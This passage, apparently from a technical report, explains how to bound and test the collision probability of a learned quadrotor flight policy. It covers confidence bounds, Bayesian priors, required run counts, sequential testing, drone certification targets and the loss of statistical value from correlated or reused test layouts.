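Dietrich and colleagues describe the bound as virtually perfectly tight, meaning it is false exactly as often as the confidence level allows. It is looser when there are few failures, because the number of collisions must be a whole number. If *q* is 2%, the bound is never false, because even a batch with no collisions gives 2.95%. If *q* is 4%, the bound is false only for batches with no collisions, which are 1.7% of all batches.

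*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) obtains a bound with exactly 95% confidence by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. After 100 runs without a collision, the upper bound on the collision probability would fall anywhere from zero to 2.95%, depending on the random number, and in 5% of cases it would be exactly zero. This method may suit a comparison of research methods, but a developer would struggle to defend a safety claim that depends partly on a random draw. Clopper–Pearson is the best available bound without this random element.

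Vincent and colleagues also checked the bound in experiments with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. In each run, the robot carried out a fixed sequence of 20 commands from a random starting state, and the run failed if the robot's body left a set range of heights. They estimated the true failure probability from 10,000 runs. Then they computed 1,000 bounds at 80% confidence, each from a fresh batch of 100 runs. Some bounds fell below the estimated true value, but no more than the 20% that the confidence level permits.

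A second experiment tested 20 sequences of random commands against a limit of 30% failures, with ten runs per batch. At 80% confidence, a sequence passes this test if it fails at most once. Over 1,000 repetitions of each test, no sequence that exceeded the limit passed more than 20% of the time. The experiments confirm that the theorem and the code agree. The runs were independent by construction and involved no real robot, so they provide no evidence on whether the two assumptions hold elsewhere.

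### What 95% confidence means

The 2.95% is an upper limit on *q*, so the common reading that "the policy is 97% safe" is wrong. A clean batch fits a *q* of zero best, but it is also compatible with 0.01% or 1%. The phrase also understates the possible risk over repeated use. If *q* were 2.95%, a quadrotor that flew through 100 more windows would have a 95% chance of at least one collision. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) make a similar point about drug reactions in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*. If none occur among *n* patients, three could quite possibly occur among another *n*.

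Concluding that "the policy is 95% likely to be safe" is a different mistake. The 95% applies to the procedure over all batches, including those with collisions. How many of the clean batches come from unsafe policies depends on which policies the developers test. Suppose they train 1,000 policies, of which 950 have a failure probability of 3% and 50 have one of 0.1%. About 45 of the worse policies produce a clean batch (950 × 0.97^100), and so do about 45 of the better ones (50 × 0.999^100). The developers report an upper bound of 2.95% for all 90, which is false for half of them. The procedure still meets its 95% guarantee, because only about 45 of the 1,000 bounds are false.

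The same applies to a pass mark such as the one in *CORE-RL*. At 95% confidence, a policy that exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, but the share of passing policies that exceed the limit can be much larger.

The bound also varies from batch to batch. If *q* is 2%, a batch of 100 runs contains four or more collisions 14% of the time, about as often as it contains none. The same policy could get a bound of 2.95% from one batch and 8.9% or more from the next. The policy that Azad and colleagues tested among 12 obstacles in a tight arena had no collisions in 128 runs, which gives a bound of 2.3%, but a second batch of the same size could give a higher one.

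Whether 2.95% is low enough depends partly on how often the alternative collides. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of a drug trial with no liver failures in 3,000 patient-years. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 1 per 1,000 patient-years. If the normal rate is 1 per 100,000, the trial can only rule out more than a hundredfold increase. Similarly, if a conventional controller collides at one window in 10,000, the 100 runs without a collision only rule out that the learned policy collides more than 295 times as often.

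### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability that the policy is safe, but it needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for *q* before the batch. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), with mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). Roughly, *a* is a number of imaginary collisions and *b* is a number of imaginary clean runs. After *k* collisions in *n* runs, the distribution becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*).

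The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all values of *q* as equally likely. After 100 clean runs it becomes Beta(1, 101), which puts 95% of the probability below 2.92%, almost the same as the exact bound. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard way to express a lack of knowledge. It puts more weight near zero and one, and after the same runs 95% of the probability is below 1.9%. The mean of *q* after the batch is 0.98% with the uniform prior and 0.50% with the Jeffreys prior.

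The choice of prior matters when none of the 100 runs ends in a collision, although it normally wouldn't with that many runs. With 50 collisions in 100 runs, both priors put the limit at about 58%. With no collisions, the data rule out large values of *q* but hardly distinguish between small ones. A policy with a *q* of 0.1% completes 100 runs without a collision 90% of the time, and one with a *q* of 0.01% does so 99% of the time. The probability assigned to each small value therefore depends almost entirely on the prior.

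Winkler and colleagues object to both standard priors because each assumes a 50% chance that *q* is above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe of a system they were about to test. They recommend a prior based on what is already known. In their example, an old contrast agent for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's rate. A prior centred on the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%, gives 0.11%.

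Prior knowledge can also raise the limit. Suppose earlier versions of the window policy collided in about 3% of runs, and the developers give this the weight of three collisions in 100 runs. The 100 clean runs then update the prior from Beta(3, 97) to Beta(3, 197), and the 95% limit is 3.1%, slightly above the Clopper–Pearson bound. Stating the prior lets a sceptic replace it and recalculate. The Clopper–Pearson bound is easier to defend when a safety claim has to persuade people with different prior beliefs, as long as nobody reads it as a probability that the policy is safe.

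Winkler and colleagues also warn about using an upper bound in further calculations. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was 1.8% when they used the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% when they used the mean from their Bayesian analysis. The upper limit, though supposedly cautious, made a real illness look less likely. Someone assessing a quadrotor's collision alarm could make the same error. If the alarm has never gone off falsely in tests, assuming the highest false-alarm rate compatible with the data makes a real warning look less credible.

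### What recorded clearances add

A collision count is the same whether a pass leaves 4 mm of clearance or 20 cm. If the developers also recorded each run's clearance, they can make a stronger claim from the same batch. At 95% confidence, at least 97% of new runs will have a clearance no smaller than the smallest in the 100 runs.

Let *c* be the clearance that 2.95% of all runs fall below. The probability that none of the 100 runs falls below *c* is 0.9705^100, or 5%. In the other 95% of batches, the smallest recorded clearance is below *c*, so at least 97.05% of new runs will exceed that smallest clearance. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) proves the general result for any score that measures how safely a run went. The smallest score in *n* runs is a lower limit for at least a share 1 − ε of new runs, with confidence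 1 − (1 − ε)^*n*. In tests on three known distributions at four values of ε, with 30 repetitions of 5,000 samples each, all 360 limits held.

If the smallest clearance in the window batch is 4 cm, the developers can claim that at least 97% of new runs will keep a clearance of 4 cm or more. The collision count alone would support only a clearance above zero. The upper bound on the failure probability stays at 2.95%, because the remaining runs might pass at 3 cm or hit the wall.

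The smallest clearance may come from one unusual run, so the developers may prefer to use a higher rank, such as the second- or third-smallest. Vincent and colleagues give the bound for any rank. It can be read from the table of collisions above by counting each run with a clearance below the chosen value as a collision. With 95% confidence, at least 95.3% of new runs will have a clearance no smaller than the second-smallest, and at least 93.8% will have one no smaller than the third-smallest. The 95% confidence applies to each claim separately, so the developers should choose the rank before they see the results.

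To bound an average, or a tail average (the average over the worst few per cent of runs), Vincent and colleagues require a known worst case, because a rare run that is missing from the sample can greatly change the average. Suppose one run in 1,000 causes expensive damage and the rest cause none. About 90% of 100-run batches contain no expensive run, so their records look identical whether that run costs €1,000 or €1 million, even though the average cost per run is €1 in the first case and €1,000 in the second. Bounding a percentile does not require a known worst case, because a percentile does not depend on how bad the runs beyond it are. If there is no known worst case, developers can cap the recorded value and bound the average of the capped values.

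The bound on an average moves a share √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) of the probability from the best runs to the worst case. With 100 runs and 95% confidence, this share is 12.2%. Suppose the developers count any overlap of more than 20 cm as 20 cm, and every run kept a clearance of 8 cm. The average clearance is then at least 0.878 × 8 − 0.122 × 20 = 4.6 cm. For the average over the worst 10% of runs, the bound is −20 cm, the worst case the developers assumed at the start, because the 12.2% share is larger than that 10%.

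## How many runs does a given safety claim need?

To claim at 95% confidence that the window policy collides in at most 1% of runs, the developers need 299 runs without a collision, about three times as many as they made.

### The planning formula

The bound for a clean batch comes from setting (1 − *q*)^*n* equal to δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. To plan a test, the developers choose the failure rate *p* they want to rule out and solve for the number of runs instead:

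*n* ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − *p*)

With δ = 0.05 and *p* = 0.01, the right-hand side is 298.1, which rounds up to 299 runs. If the developers allow one or two collisions, they replace (1 − *p*)^*n* with the binomial sum and find the smallest *n* for which it is at most δ. The table gives the number of runs at 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | No collisions | Up to one | Up to two |
|---|---|---|---|
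| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs, but raising the confidence level adds far fewer. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, 99% confidence requires 459 runs without a failure, and 99.9% confidence requires 688.

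These run counts stay the same if the developers also vary the wind and the battery's weight, and Akella and colleagues prove an equivalent result for their own method. With PX4 and Gazebo running at ten times real time, 299 five-second runs take two and a half minutes, and 29,956 take about four hours.

Readers can check a claim against the table only if they know how many runs it is based on. Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed learning methods for robot hands in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* and found a trial count in only 70 of 113 papers.

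### Good policies that fail the test

The 299-run test often rejects policies that meet the requirement. A policy that fails 0.5% of the time, half the limit, passes with probability 0.995^299, or 22%. To pass 95% of the time, a policy would need a failure probability of about 0.017%, roughly 1/58 of the limit. The power of the test is the probability that it passes a policy that meets the requirement.

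Allowing a few collisions in a longer test raises the power without making the test any easier for a policy at the limit.

| Test | Pass rate at 1% failures | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 runs, no collisions | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 runs, up to one | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 runs, up to two | 5% | 39% | 97% |

The 628-run test works well if the developers expect a failure rate of about 0.1%, but they need a much longer test if they expect 0.5%, because that is so close to 1%. A test of about 3,140 runs that allows up to 22 collisions would pass a policy with a 0.5% failure rate about 95% of the time and one with a 1% failure rate about 5% of the time.

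A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a policy exceeds the limit. The test may have been too short to show whether it does.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Some papers choose the number of runs with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives much larger numbers. For *n* independent results between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls short of the true mean by ε or more is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). Keeping this bound at or below δ requires *n* ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²), the form used in *Voronoi Partition-based Scenario Reduction for Fast Sampling-based Stochastic Reachability Computation* (2018). For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, the formula gives about 15,000 runs, fifty times the exact count of 299.

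Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible failure rate, including 50%, where outcomes vary most from run to run. The exact calculation needs fewer runs because it accounts for how little outcomes vary when failures are rare. The gap widens as the margin ε shrinks, because Hoeffding's count grows with the square of 1/ε. For a margin of 0.1 percentage points, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.5 million runs, compared with 2,995 for the exact calculation.

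The inequality also gives a weaker bound once the runs are complete. After 100 runs without a collision, its upper bound on the failure probability is 12.2%, compared with 2.95% from the exact formula. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) nevertheless applies the inequality to batches without failures, where the exact formula is just as simple.

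*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to validate a learned policy on fresh runs after training. That version covers errors in both directions and divides the accepted risk among several safety constraints. With a single constraint, a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs. Hoeffding's inequality has a short formula, which is convenient in a proof, and it also covers results other than pass or fail, such as capped clearances. Developers who only need to count collisions have no reason to do extra runs for that generality.

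### Stopping early and adding runs

Developers usually see results as they arrive, and they may want to stop or extend a test in response. Stopping a 628-run test at the third collision is harmless because the policy can no longer pass, but adding runs after a disappointing result can do harm because it gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass.

Suppose a policy has a failure probability of exactly 1%. The developers plan 299 runs and will accept the policy if none ends in a collision. If they see a collision, they extend the test to 473 runs and allow one. If they see more than one, they extend it to 628 runs and allow two. The policy would pass each of these tests alone 5% of the time, but it passes the combined procedure 9.3% of the time. If the developers kept extending the test without limit, the policy would be certain to pass eventually.

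*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem in comparisons between two policies. The paper repeats Barnard's test, a standard method for a fixed number of trials, as results come in. Used this way, the test finds a difference between equally good policies more often than its stated error rate allows. *AnyRank* (2026) also warns that evaluators who stop whenever they choose will get extra false positives unless they correct for it.

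A sequential test builds the correction in. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The developers choose a good failure rate, here 0.1%, and a bad one, here 1%, and accept a 5% risk of error in each direction. After each run, they divide the probability of the results so far under the bad rate by their probability under the good rate. A clean run multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and a collision multiplies it by 10. The developers accept the policy when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, and reject it when the ratio reaches 19.

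If no collisions occur, the test accepts the policy after 326 runs. Each collision shifts the likelihood ratio tenfold towards rejection, and it takes about 254 more collision-free runs to cancel that shift. The test rejects the policy if a second collision occurs by run 185 or a third by run 440.

A policy with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 72% chance of passing in the minimum 326 runs, about half as many as the 628-run test takes. A policy with a rate of 1% has its second collision after 200 runs on average, so it often fails early. But a sequential test with no collisions takes 27 more runs than the fixed plan of 299, and sequential testing has no fixed end. Wald's thresholds are also approximate, so they guarantee that each error rate is at most 5.3%, not exactly 5%.

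A confidence sequence gives the developers an upper bound after every run, and with 95% confidence all of these bounds are true at once. The developers can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. One simple version divides the probability of the results, averaged over all failure rates from 0 to 1, by their probability under one particular rate *q*. If *q* is the true rate, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test continues. The developers can therefore rule out any *q* for which it does. After *n* clean runs the average is 1/(*n* + 1), which gives the upper bound

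1 − (0.05/(*n* + 1))^(1/*n*)

After 100 clean runs, this bound is 7.3%, compared with 2.95% in the fixed test. Reaching 1% takes 984 clean runs instead of 299. Versions of the bound whose average gives more weight to low failure rates need fewer runs when collisions are rare.

Recent sequential tests for robots mostly compare policies with each other. In STEP, a method by Snyder and colleagues, the evaluator sets a maximum number of trials and spreads the permitted error evenly over them. An optimiser works out in advance which results justify stopping after each trial. In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP and two older sequential methods would all have detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials per policy. When two policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, none of the methods reached a decision.

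The case closest to collision testing was a simulated cube-stacking task, where one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time. STEP needed 225 trials per policy to tell them apart with a 1% risk of error, and the older methods needed 329 and 417. The calculation is the same if one policy never collides and the other collides in 3% of runs.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to scores that give partial credit, and reports needing 25% to 35% fewer simulations, a reduction of about 500 to 700. *AnyRank* extends sequential comparison to rankings of several policies. These methods could show that a new version of the window policy is better than the old one, but not that either has a failure probability below 1%.

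### From runs to missions and flight hours

A delivery route might include 20 windows. If the chance of collision at each window is 1% and the passages are independent, the chance of at least one collision on the route is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

To limit the collision risk to 1% for the whole route, the developers need a failure probability of at most 0.05% per window, which takes 5,962 collision-free runs to show at 95% confidence. They could instead simulate the complete route 299 times without a collision. This takes almost the same amount of simulation (5,980 window passages), but it does not assume that the passages within a route are independent, and it includes errors that carry over from one window to the next, such as a drifting position estimate.

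This conversion depends a good deal on whether the passages are independent. If a deterministic policy flies through the same window 20 times under identical conditions, it either collides on the first passage or never does, so the risk over the 20 passages is still 1%. Whatever the dependence, the risk can't exceed 20 × 1%, or 20%.

To calculate a failure rate per flight hour, the developers also need to know how often the quadrotor reaches a window. At one window every 30 seconds, or 120 per hour, a 1% failure probability per window means an average of 1.2 collisions per flight hour.

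### Targets in drone regulation

Aviation authorities usually state their targets per flight hour. In Europe, operators of higher-risk drone flights can assess them with a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment). EASA's *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, contains the current version. Its targets protect people and aircraft not involved in the operation:

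| Risk | Target |
|---|---|
| People on the ground | Fewer than 10⁻⁶ fatalities per flight hour |
| Other aircraft, mainly in uncontrolled airspace | Fewer than 10⁻⁷ mid-air collisions per flight hour |
| Other aircraft, mainly in controlled airspace | 10⁻⁹ mid-air collisions per flight hour |

SORA then assigns each operation a level from I to VI, called its SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level). EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) sets the highest permitted rate of loss of control at 10^(−SAIL) per flight hour, which is 10⁻³ at SAIL III. It uses the rule of three to convert this rate into 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control. The 2025 text sets minimums of 30, 300 and 3,000 hours at SAIL I, II and III, and describes this kind of test as infeasible from SAIL IV upwards. The UK Civil Aviation Authority, in *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, adds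 30,000 hours for SAIL IV, which would take one aircraft almost three and a half years of continuous flight.

Even 3,000 hours is a demanding test. In a comment to EASA, the drone maker Wingtra gave 300 flight hours as an example of an aircraft's service life, and at that rate the test would use up ten aircraft. The test also has low power, like any zero-failure test. A design that loses control once in 10,000 hours on average, ten times better than the SAIL III limit, has only a 74% chance of passing.

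The manufacturer must freeze the design before the test begins, and later changes may invalidate hours already flown. Retraining a neural network would presumably count as such a change. EASA lets applicants replace some flight hours with ground or laboratory tests if these give at least the same confidence in the design, which could allow some simulation. But the UK CAA cautions that counting hours does not allow an accurate analysis of some systems, including software. It asks for other methods for these systems, such as model checking, in which a program examines a system's possible states.

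The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies some drone designs through a "durability and reliability" process. The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes the aim as safety equivalent to that under existing standards for other aircraft. A separate rule, Part 108, would govern routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the final text was still under review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

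To compare the window policy with these targets, the developers have to convert its collision rate per window into a rate per flight hour. Suppose the quadrotor meets 120 windows an hour and every collision causes a loss of control. The SAIL III limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour then allows one collision in 120,000 passages, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 360,000 runs without a collision. PX4 and Gazebo could complete them in 50 hours at ten times real time. The result would apply only to window collisions, while the limit also includes motor failures, lost radio links and everything else that can end a flight.

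### Extreme reliability

For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 34 years to fly that many hours. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, used similar numbers to argue that testing alone cannot establish such reliability for software.

Littlewood and Strigini also gave a Bayesian version of the argument. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about one half. For the window policy, 100 clean runs and a uniform prior give a probability of 101/201, or about 50%, that the next 100 will also be clean. To be confident of a billion hours without failure, an assessor would need several billion hours of experience or some other source of knowledge.

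Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in a study for the RAND Corporation. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its makers would need to record 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving at 25 miles per hour around the clock would take over 12 years to cover that distance.

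Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reply that developers rarely start from ignorance. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, does not require a complete prior distribution. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. After *n* clean runs, the confidence that the failure rate is at most *p* is then

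θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

In the worst case, all the probability in favour of the system is exactly at ε, and all the probability against it is just above *p*, where failures are hardest to detect.

For the car example, Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs only 69 million fatality-free miles. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure.

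The same formula applies to the window policy. Suppose the developers want 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%, and their goal is a probability of 0.01%. They need 76 clean runs if they are already 90% confident of meeting the goal, 296 if they are 50% confident and 517 if they are 10% confident.

This helps with moderate targets but does little for extreme ones. At 90% prior confidence, the method reduces the number of clean runs needed by a factor of about four, whatever the target. A one-in-a-billion target still needs about 750 million. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal ε. A failure during testing also increases the amount of testing needed. With one fatality, Zhao and colleagues' method needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

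Software updates raise a related problem. Suppose one version of the car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor is 99% confident that the next version is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version needs 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the original version's 69 million. Developers who retrain a flight policy could face the same problem, because they may struggle to justify 99% confidence that the new network is no worse in any important respect.

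The method therefore depends on the source of the prior confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that relatively high prior confidence could make the amount of testing feasible. For conventional software, that confidence can come from proofs and a careful development process. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that these can justify the same confidence in a learned model, because failures are too easy to find. Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. A strong prior would thus be easier to justify for a quadrotor with a separate, verified system that stops it in front of obstacles than for one that relies on the network alone.

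Fast parallel simulation makes large numbers of runs much more practical. HyperDrone produces more than one million camera images per second. At one million, with 50 images per second of flight, a simulator completes 4,000 five-second runs every second. It would finish 3 billion runs in about nine days, not counting the policy's own computation. Three billion flight hours would take 17 years at that speed, or about two months on 100 such machines. Importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often and reweights the results, could reduce the number of runs needed. The car industry has already reached this scale. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation.

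But 3 billion simulated runs bound only the rate of failures in the simulator. If gusts that the simulator leaves out cause a collision in one real flight in 10,000, more runs will never reveal those collisions. The objection of Butler and Finelli and of Littlewood and Strigini therefore still applies to the real vehicle.

Simulation can still reduce the amount of real testing needed. Zhao and colleagues list it as a source of prior confidence, along with the verification of safety subsystems. If such evidence justified 90% confidence that the window policy's real failure rate is 0.01% or less, its developers would need 76 real flights without a failure, instead of 299, to support the 1% claim.

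## When is a batch worth less than its number of runs?

The 2.95% bound for 100 clean runs holds only if the runs are independent draws from the layout distribution, the developers settle on the policy before drawing them, and every run is counted. Many published batches break at least one of these conditions, and a reader can't tell from the number of runs alone.

### Many runs on few layouts

Tan and colleagues simulated 10,240 scenarios, with 160 start–goal pairs in each of 64 layouts, and one of the policies they tested never collided. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on that policy's failure probability would be 0.03%. But runs on the same layout share obstacles. If a layout contains a gap that the policy misjudges, many of its 160 runs may end in a collision, while a layout without such a gap may produce none.

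A more cautious calculation treats each layout as a single test of 160 runs, which the policy fails if it collides at least once. The policy passed all 64 tests, which gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/64), or 4.6%.

The two figures bound different quantities:

- The 0.03% bounds the average failure probability for new start–goal pairs on the same 64 layouts, provided the pairs are random draws. It extends to new layouts only if the risk is about the same on every layout.
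- The 4.6% bounds the share of new layouts on which a 160-pair test would show at least one collision. One run can't be more likely to collide than 160 runs are to include a collision, so 4.6% is also a bound on the failure probability of a single run on a new layout.

The failure probability on new layouts could be as high as 4.6%, because a policy that always collides on 4.6% of layouts and never on the others would still pass all 64 tests 5% of the time. If the risk is instead the same on every layout, a failure probability of 0.03% per pair would make 4.6% of the 160-pair tests show a collision.

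Smaller batches have the same problem. For each distribution, Azad and colleagues flew 128 runs, eight on each of 16 scenes. The clean batch in the tight arena gives a bound of 2.3% if the runs are independent, but 17% if each scene counts as a single trial. The policy in *PILOT* (2026) flew 100 trials in each of six arenas. Even with no collisions, six arenas could not support a bound below 39% on the share of arenas that cause trouble. That bound also assumes the arenas were chosen at random, but these were chosen as representative. The window example avoids the problem because each run has its own window. With ten runs at each of ten windows, the bound by window would be 26%.

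### The design effect

Between these extremes, the value of a batch depends on how similar the outcomes on one layout are. Give each run the value 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, and let *v* be the variance of one outcome. If any two runs on the same layout have correlation ρ, the total for *m* runs has variance *mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v*. Independent runs would have a total variance of *mv*. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

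design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. With *m* = 160 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 8.95, so the 10,240 runs are worth about 1,140 independent runs. A clean batch of that size gives a bound of 0.26%.

If a policy collides only on a few bad layouts, ρ is roughly the share of runs on those layouts that fail, so a correlation of 0.05 means about one in 20. A test of 160 runs on such a layout would almost certainly include a collision. At most 4.6% of layouts are therefore bad, and the failure probability is at most 5% of 4.6%, or 0.23%, close to the 0.26% from the design effect. If the policy failed in half of its runs on bad layouts, the 10,240 runs would be worth only 127 independent runs, and the bound would be 2.3%.

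To estimate ρ, the developers need the share of failed runs *fᵢ* on each layout. They calculate *B*, which is *m* times the variance of these shares between layouts, and *W*, which is the average of *fᵢ*(1 − *fᵢ*) multiplied by *m*/(*m* − 1). Then

ρ ≈ (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*m* − 1)*W*)

If the layout makes no difference, *B* and *W* are about equal and ρ is near zero. If the runs on each layout either all fail or all succeed, *W* is zero and ρ is 1.

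Correlations can be far higher than 0.05. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding policy on real robot arms, with five runs from each of five starting conditions. The policy succeeded in all 15 runs from three of the conditions but in only 3 of 10 from the other two. That puts ρ at about 0.6 or 0.75, depending on how the three successes were divided, so the 25 runs were worth six to eight independent runs. Five conditions are too few to estimate ρ precisely, and the result may not carry over to quadrotors, but the starting condition clearly decided most of the outcomes in this test.

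A batch without failures can't provide an estimate of ρ, because *B* and *W* are both zero. The developers could estimate it from an earlier version of the policy that did collide, or from near misses, such as runs with less than 5 cm of clearance. Either result is a stand-in for the correlation between the current policy's collisions. The design effect describes the spread of an average, so applying it to a bound is also only an approximation. If the developers can't defend a value of ρ, they should use the bound by layout.

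### More layouts or more runs per layout?

A batch with *k* layouts is worth at most *k*/ρ independent runs, however many runs the developers make on each layout. For 64 layouts and ρ = 0.05, that limit is 1,280. Doubling the runs per layout from 160 to 320 would raise the batch's worth from about 1,140 independent runs to about 1,210. Making the same number of extra runs on 64 new layouts instead would raise it to about 2,290.

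If a random generator produces layouts at almost no cost, one run per layout is best. More runs per layout make sense when each layout is expensive. If making a layout costs *c* and a run on it costs *r*, the most economical number of runs per layout is

*m* = √((*c*/*r*) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

At ρ = 0.05, this gives about four runs per layout if a layout costs as much as one run, and about 138 if the layout is a laser scan of a building and costs as much as 1,000 runs.

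### Choosing the best of several policies

Suppose the developers train 20 policies, each of which fails 3% of the time, and test each one on 100 new layouts. The chance that a given policy completes its batch without a collision is 0.97^100, or 4.8%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − (1 − 0.048)^20, or 62%. The developers would probably choose that policy and report an upper bound of 2.95% on its failure rate, which is false because the true rate is 3%.

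Vincent and colleagues derive a correction for this. If each of *m* separate bounds is false with probability δ′, and the batches are independent, all *m* bounds are true with probability (1 − δ′)^*m*. In that case the bound for the chosen policy is true too, whichever one the developers choose. To keep 95% confidence after the choice, they set (1 − δ′)^*m* equal to 0.95:

δ′ = 1 − 0.95^(1/*m*)

This is the Šidák correction. For 20 policies, δ′ is 0.256%, and the bound for a batch of 100 runs with no failures becomes 1 − 0.00256^(1/100), or 5.8%.

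The developers need all 20 bounds to be true when the policies are equally good, because the lowest bound then comes from the luckiest batch. If one policy is so much better that it always has the lowest bound, its bound needs no correction. The developers don't know which case applies, so they have to allow for the worse one.

Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on 20 sequences of commands for a simulated robot hand turning an egg of uncertain density and friction. They ran each sequence 30 times, picked the one with the lowest bound on a high percentile of its cost, and repeated the procedure 500 times. The bounds were supposed to be false at most 20% of the time, but they met that limit only with the correction.

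A second batch usually requires fewer extra runs than the correction. The developers can choose a policy from the first results and then test only that policy on 100 new layouts, which brings the bound for a clean batch back to 2.95%. To reach the same bound with the correction, they would need a total of 200 runs for each of the 20 policies, which means 2,000 more runs instead of 100. Without a second batch, the count of policies must include every saved version of a network that they could have chosen because of its result.

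### Layouts the policy has met before

Researchers often test every policy on the same layouts so that none gets an easier set. *Air Learning* (2019) evaluated all its policies on the same 100 random layouts, and *ScanDreamer* (2026) used the same 1,560 test episodes for all of its. The policies' results are then no longer independent, so developers must replace the Šidák correction with the slightly weaker Bonferroni correction, as Vincent and colleagues point out. The Bonferroni correction sets δ′ to δ/*m*. It works for any kind of dependence because the chance that at least one bound is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. For 20 policies and 100 clean runs, the bound still rounds to 5.8%.

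No such formula helps if the developers tune a policy on the test layouts. Suppose the window policy collides at three of 100 windows. The developers add those three to the training data, retrain, and repeat the test on the same 100 windows until none causes a collision. This result shows that the policy can fly through those windows, but gives no bound on its collision rate at others. The developers need to draw new windows for the final test. The same applies after any change they make in response to a result. *Aero-VPA* (2026), for example, describes a quadrotor system that gained a rule-based safety shield after an evaluation exposed the limits of its learned safety layer.

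Overlap with the training layouts has a similar effect. A network trained on a layout may do well there without being able to handle others like it. The learned policy in AirPlayground, for example, collided much more often in new places than in familiar ones. Training and testing on separate draws from the same generator avoids this overlap, but the result still applies only to that generator. The baseline policy of Azad and colleagues succeeded in about 99% of runs on the kind of layout it had trained on, but in 90.3% on average over 18 other kinds. AirDreamer, the main baseline in *ScanDreamer*, succeeded in 61.8% of runs on new layouts of the training kinds, 44.5% when walls were longer or gaps narrower than in training, and 25.3% on mostly new kinds of layout. The less familiar layouts also required longer detours, which explains part of that decline.

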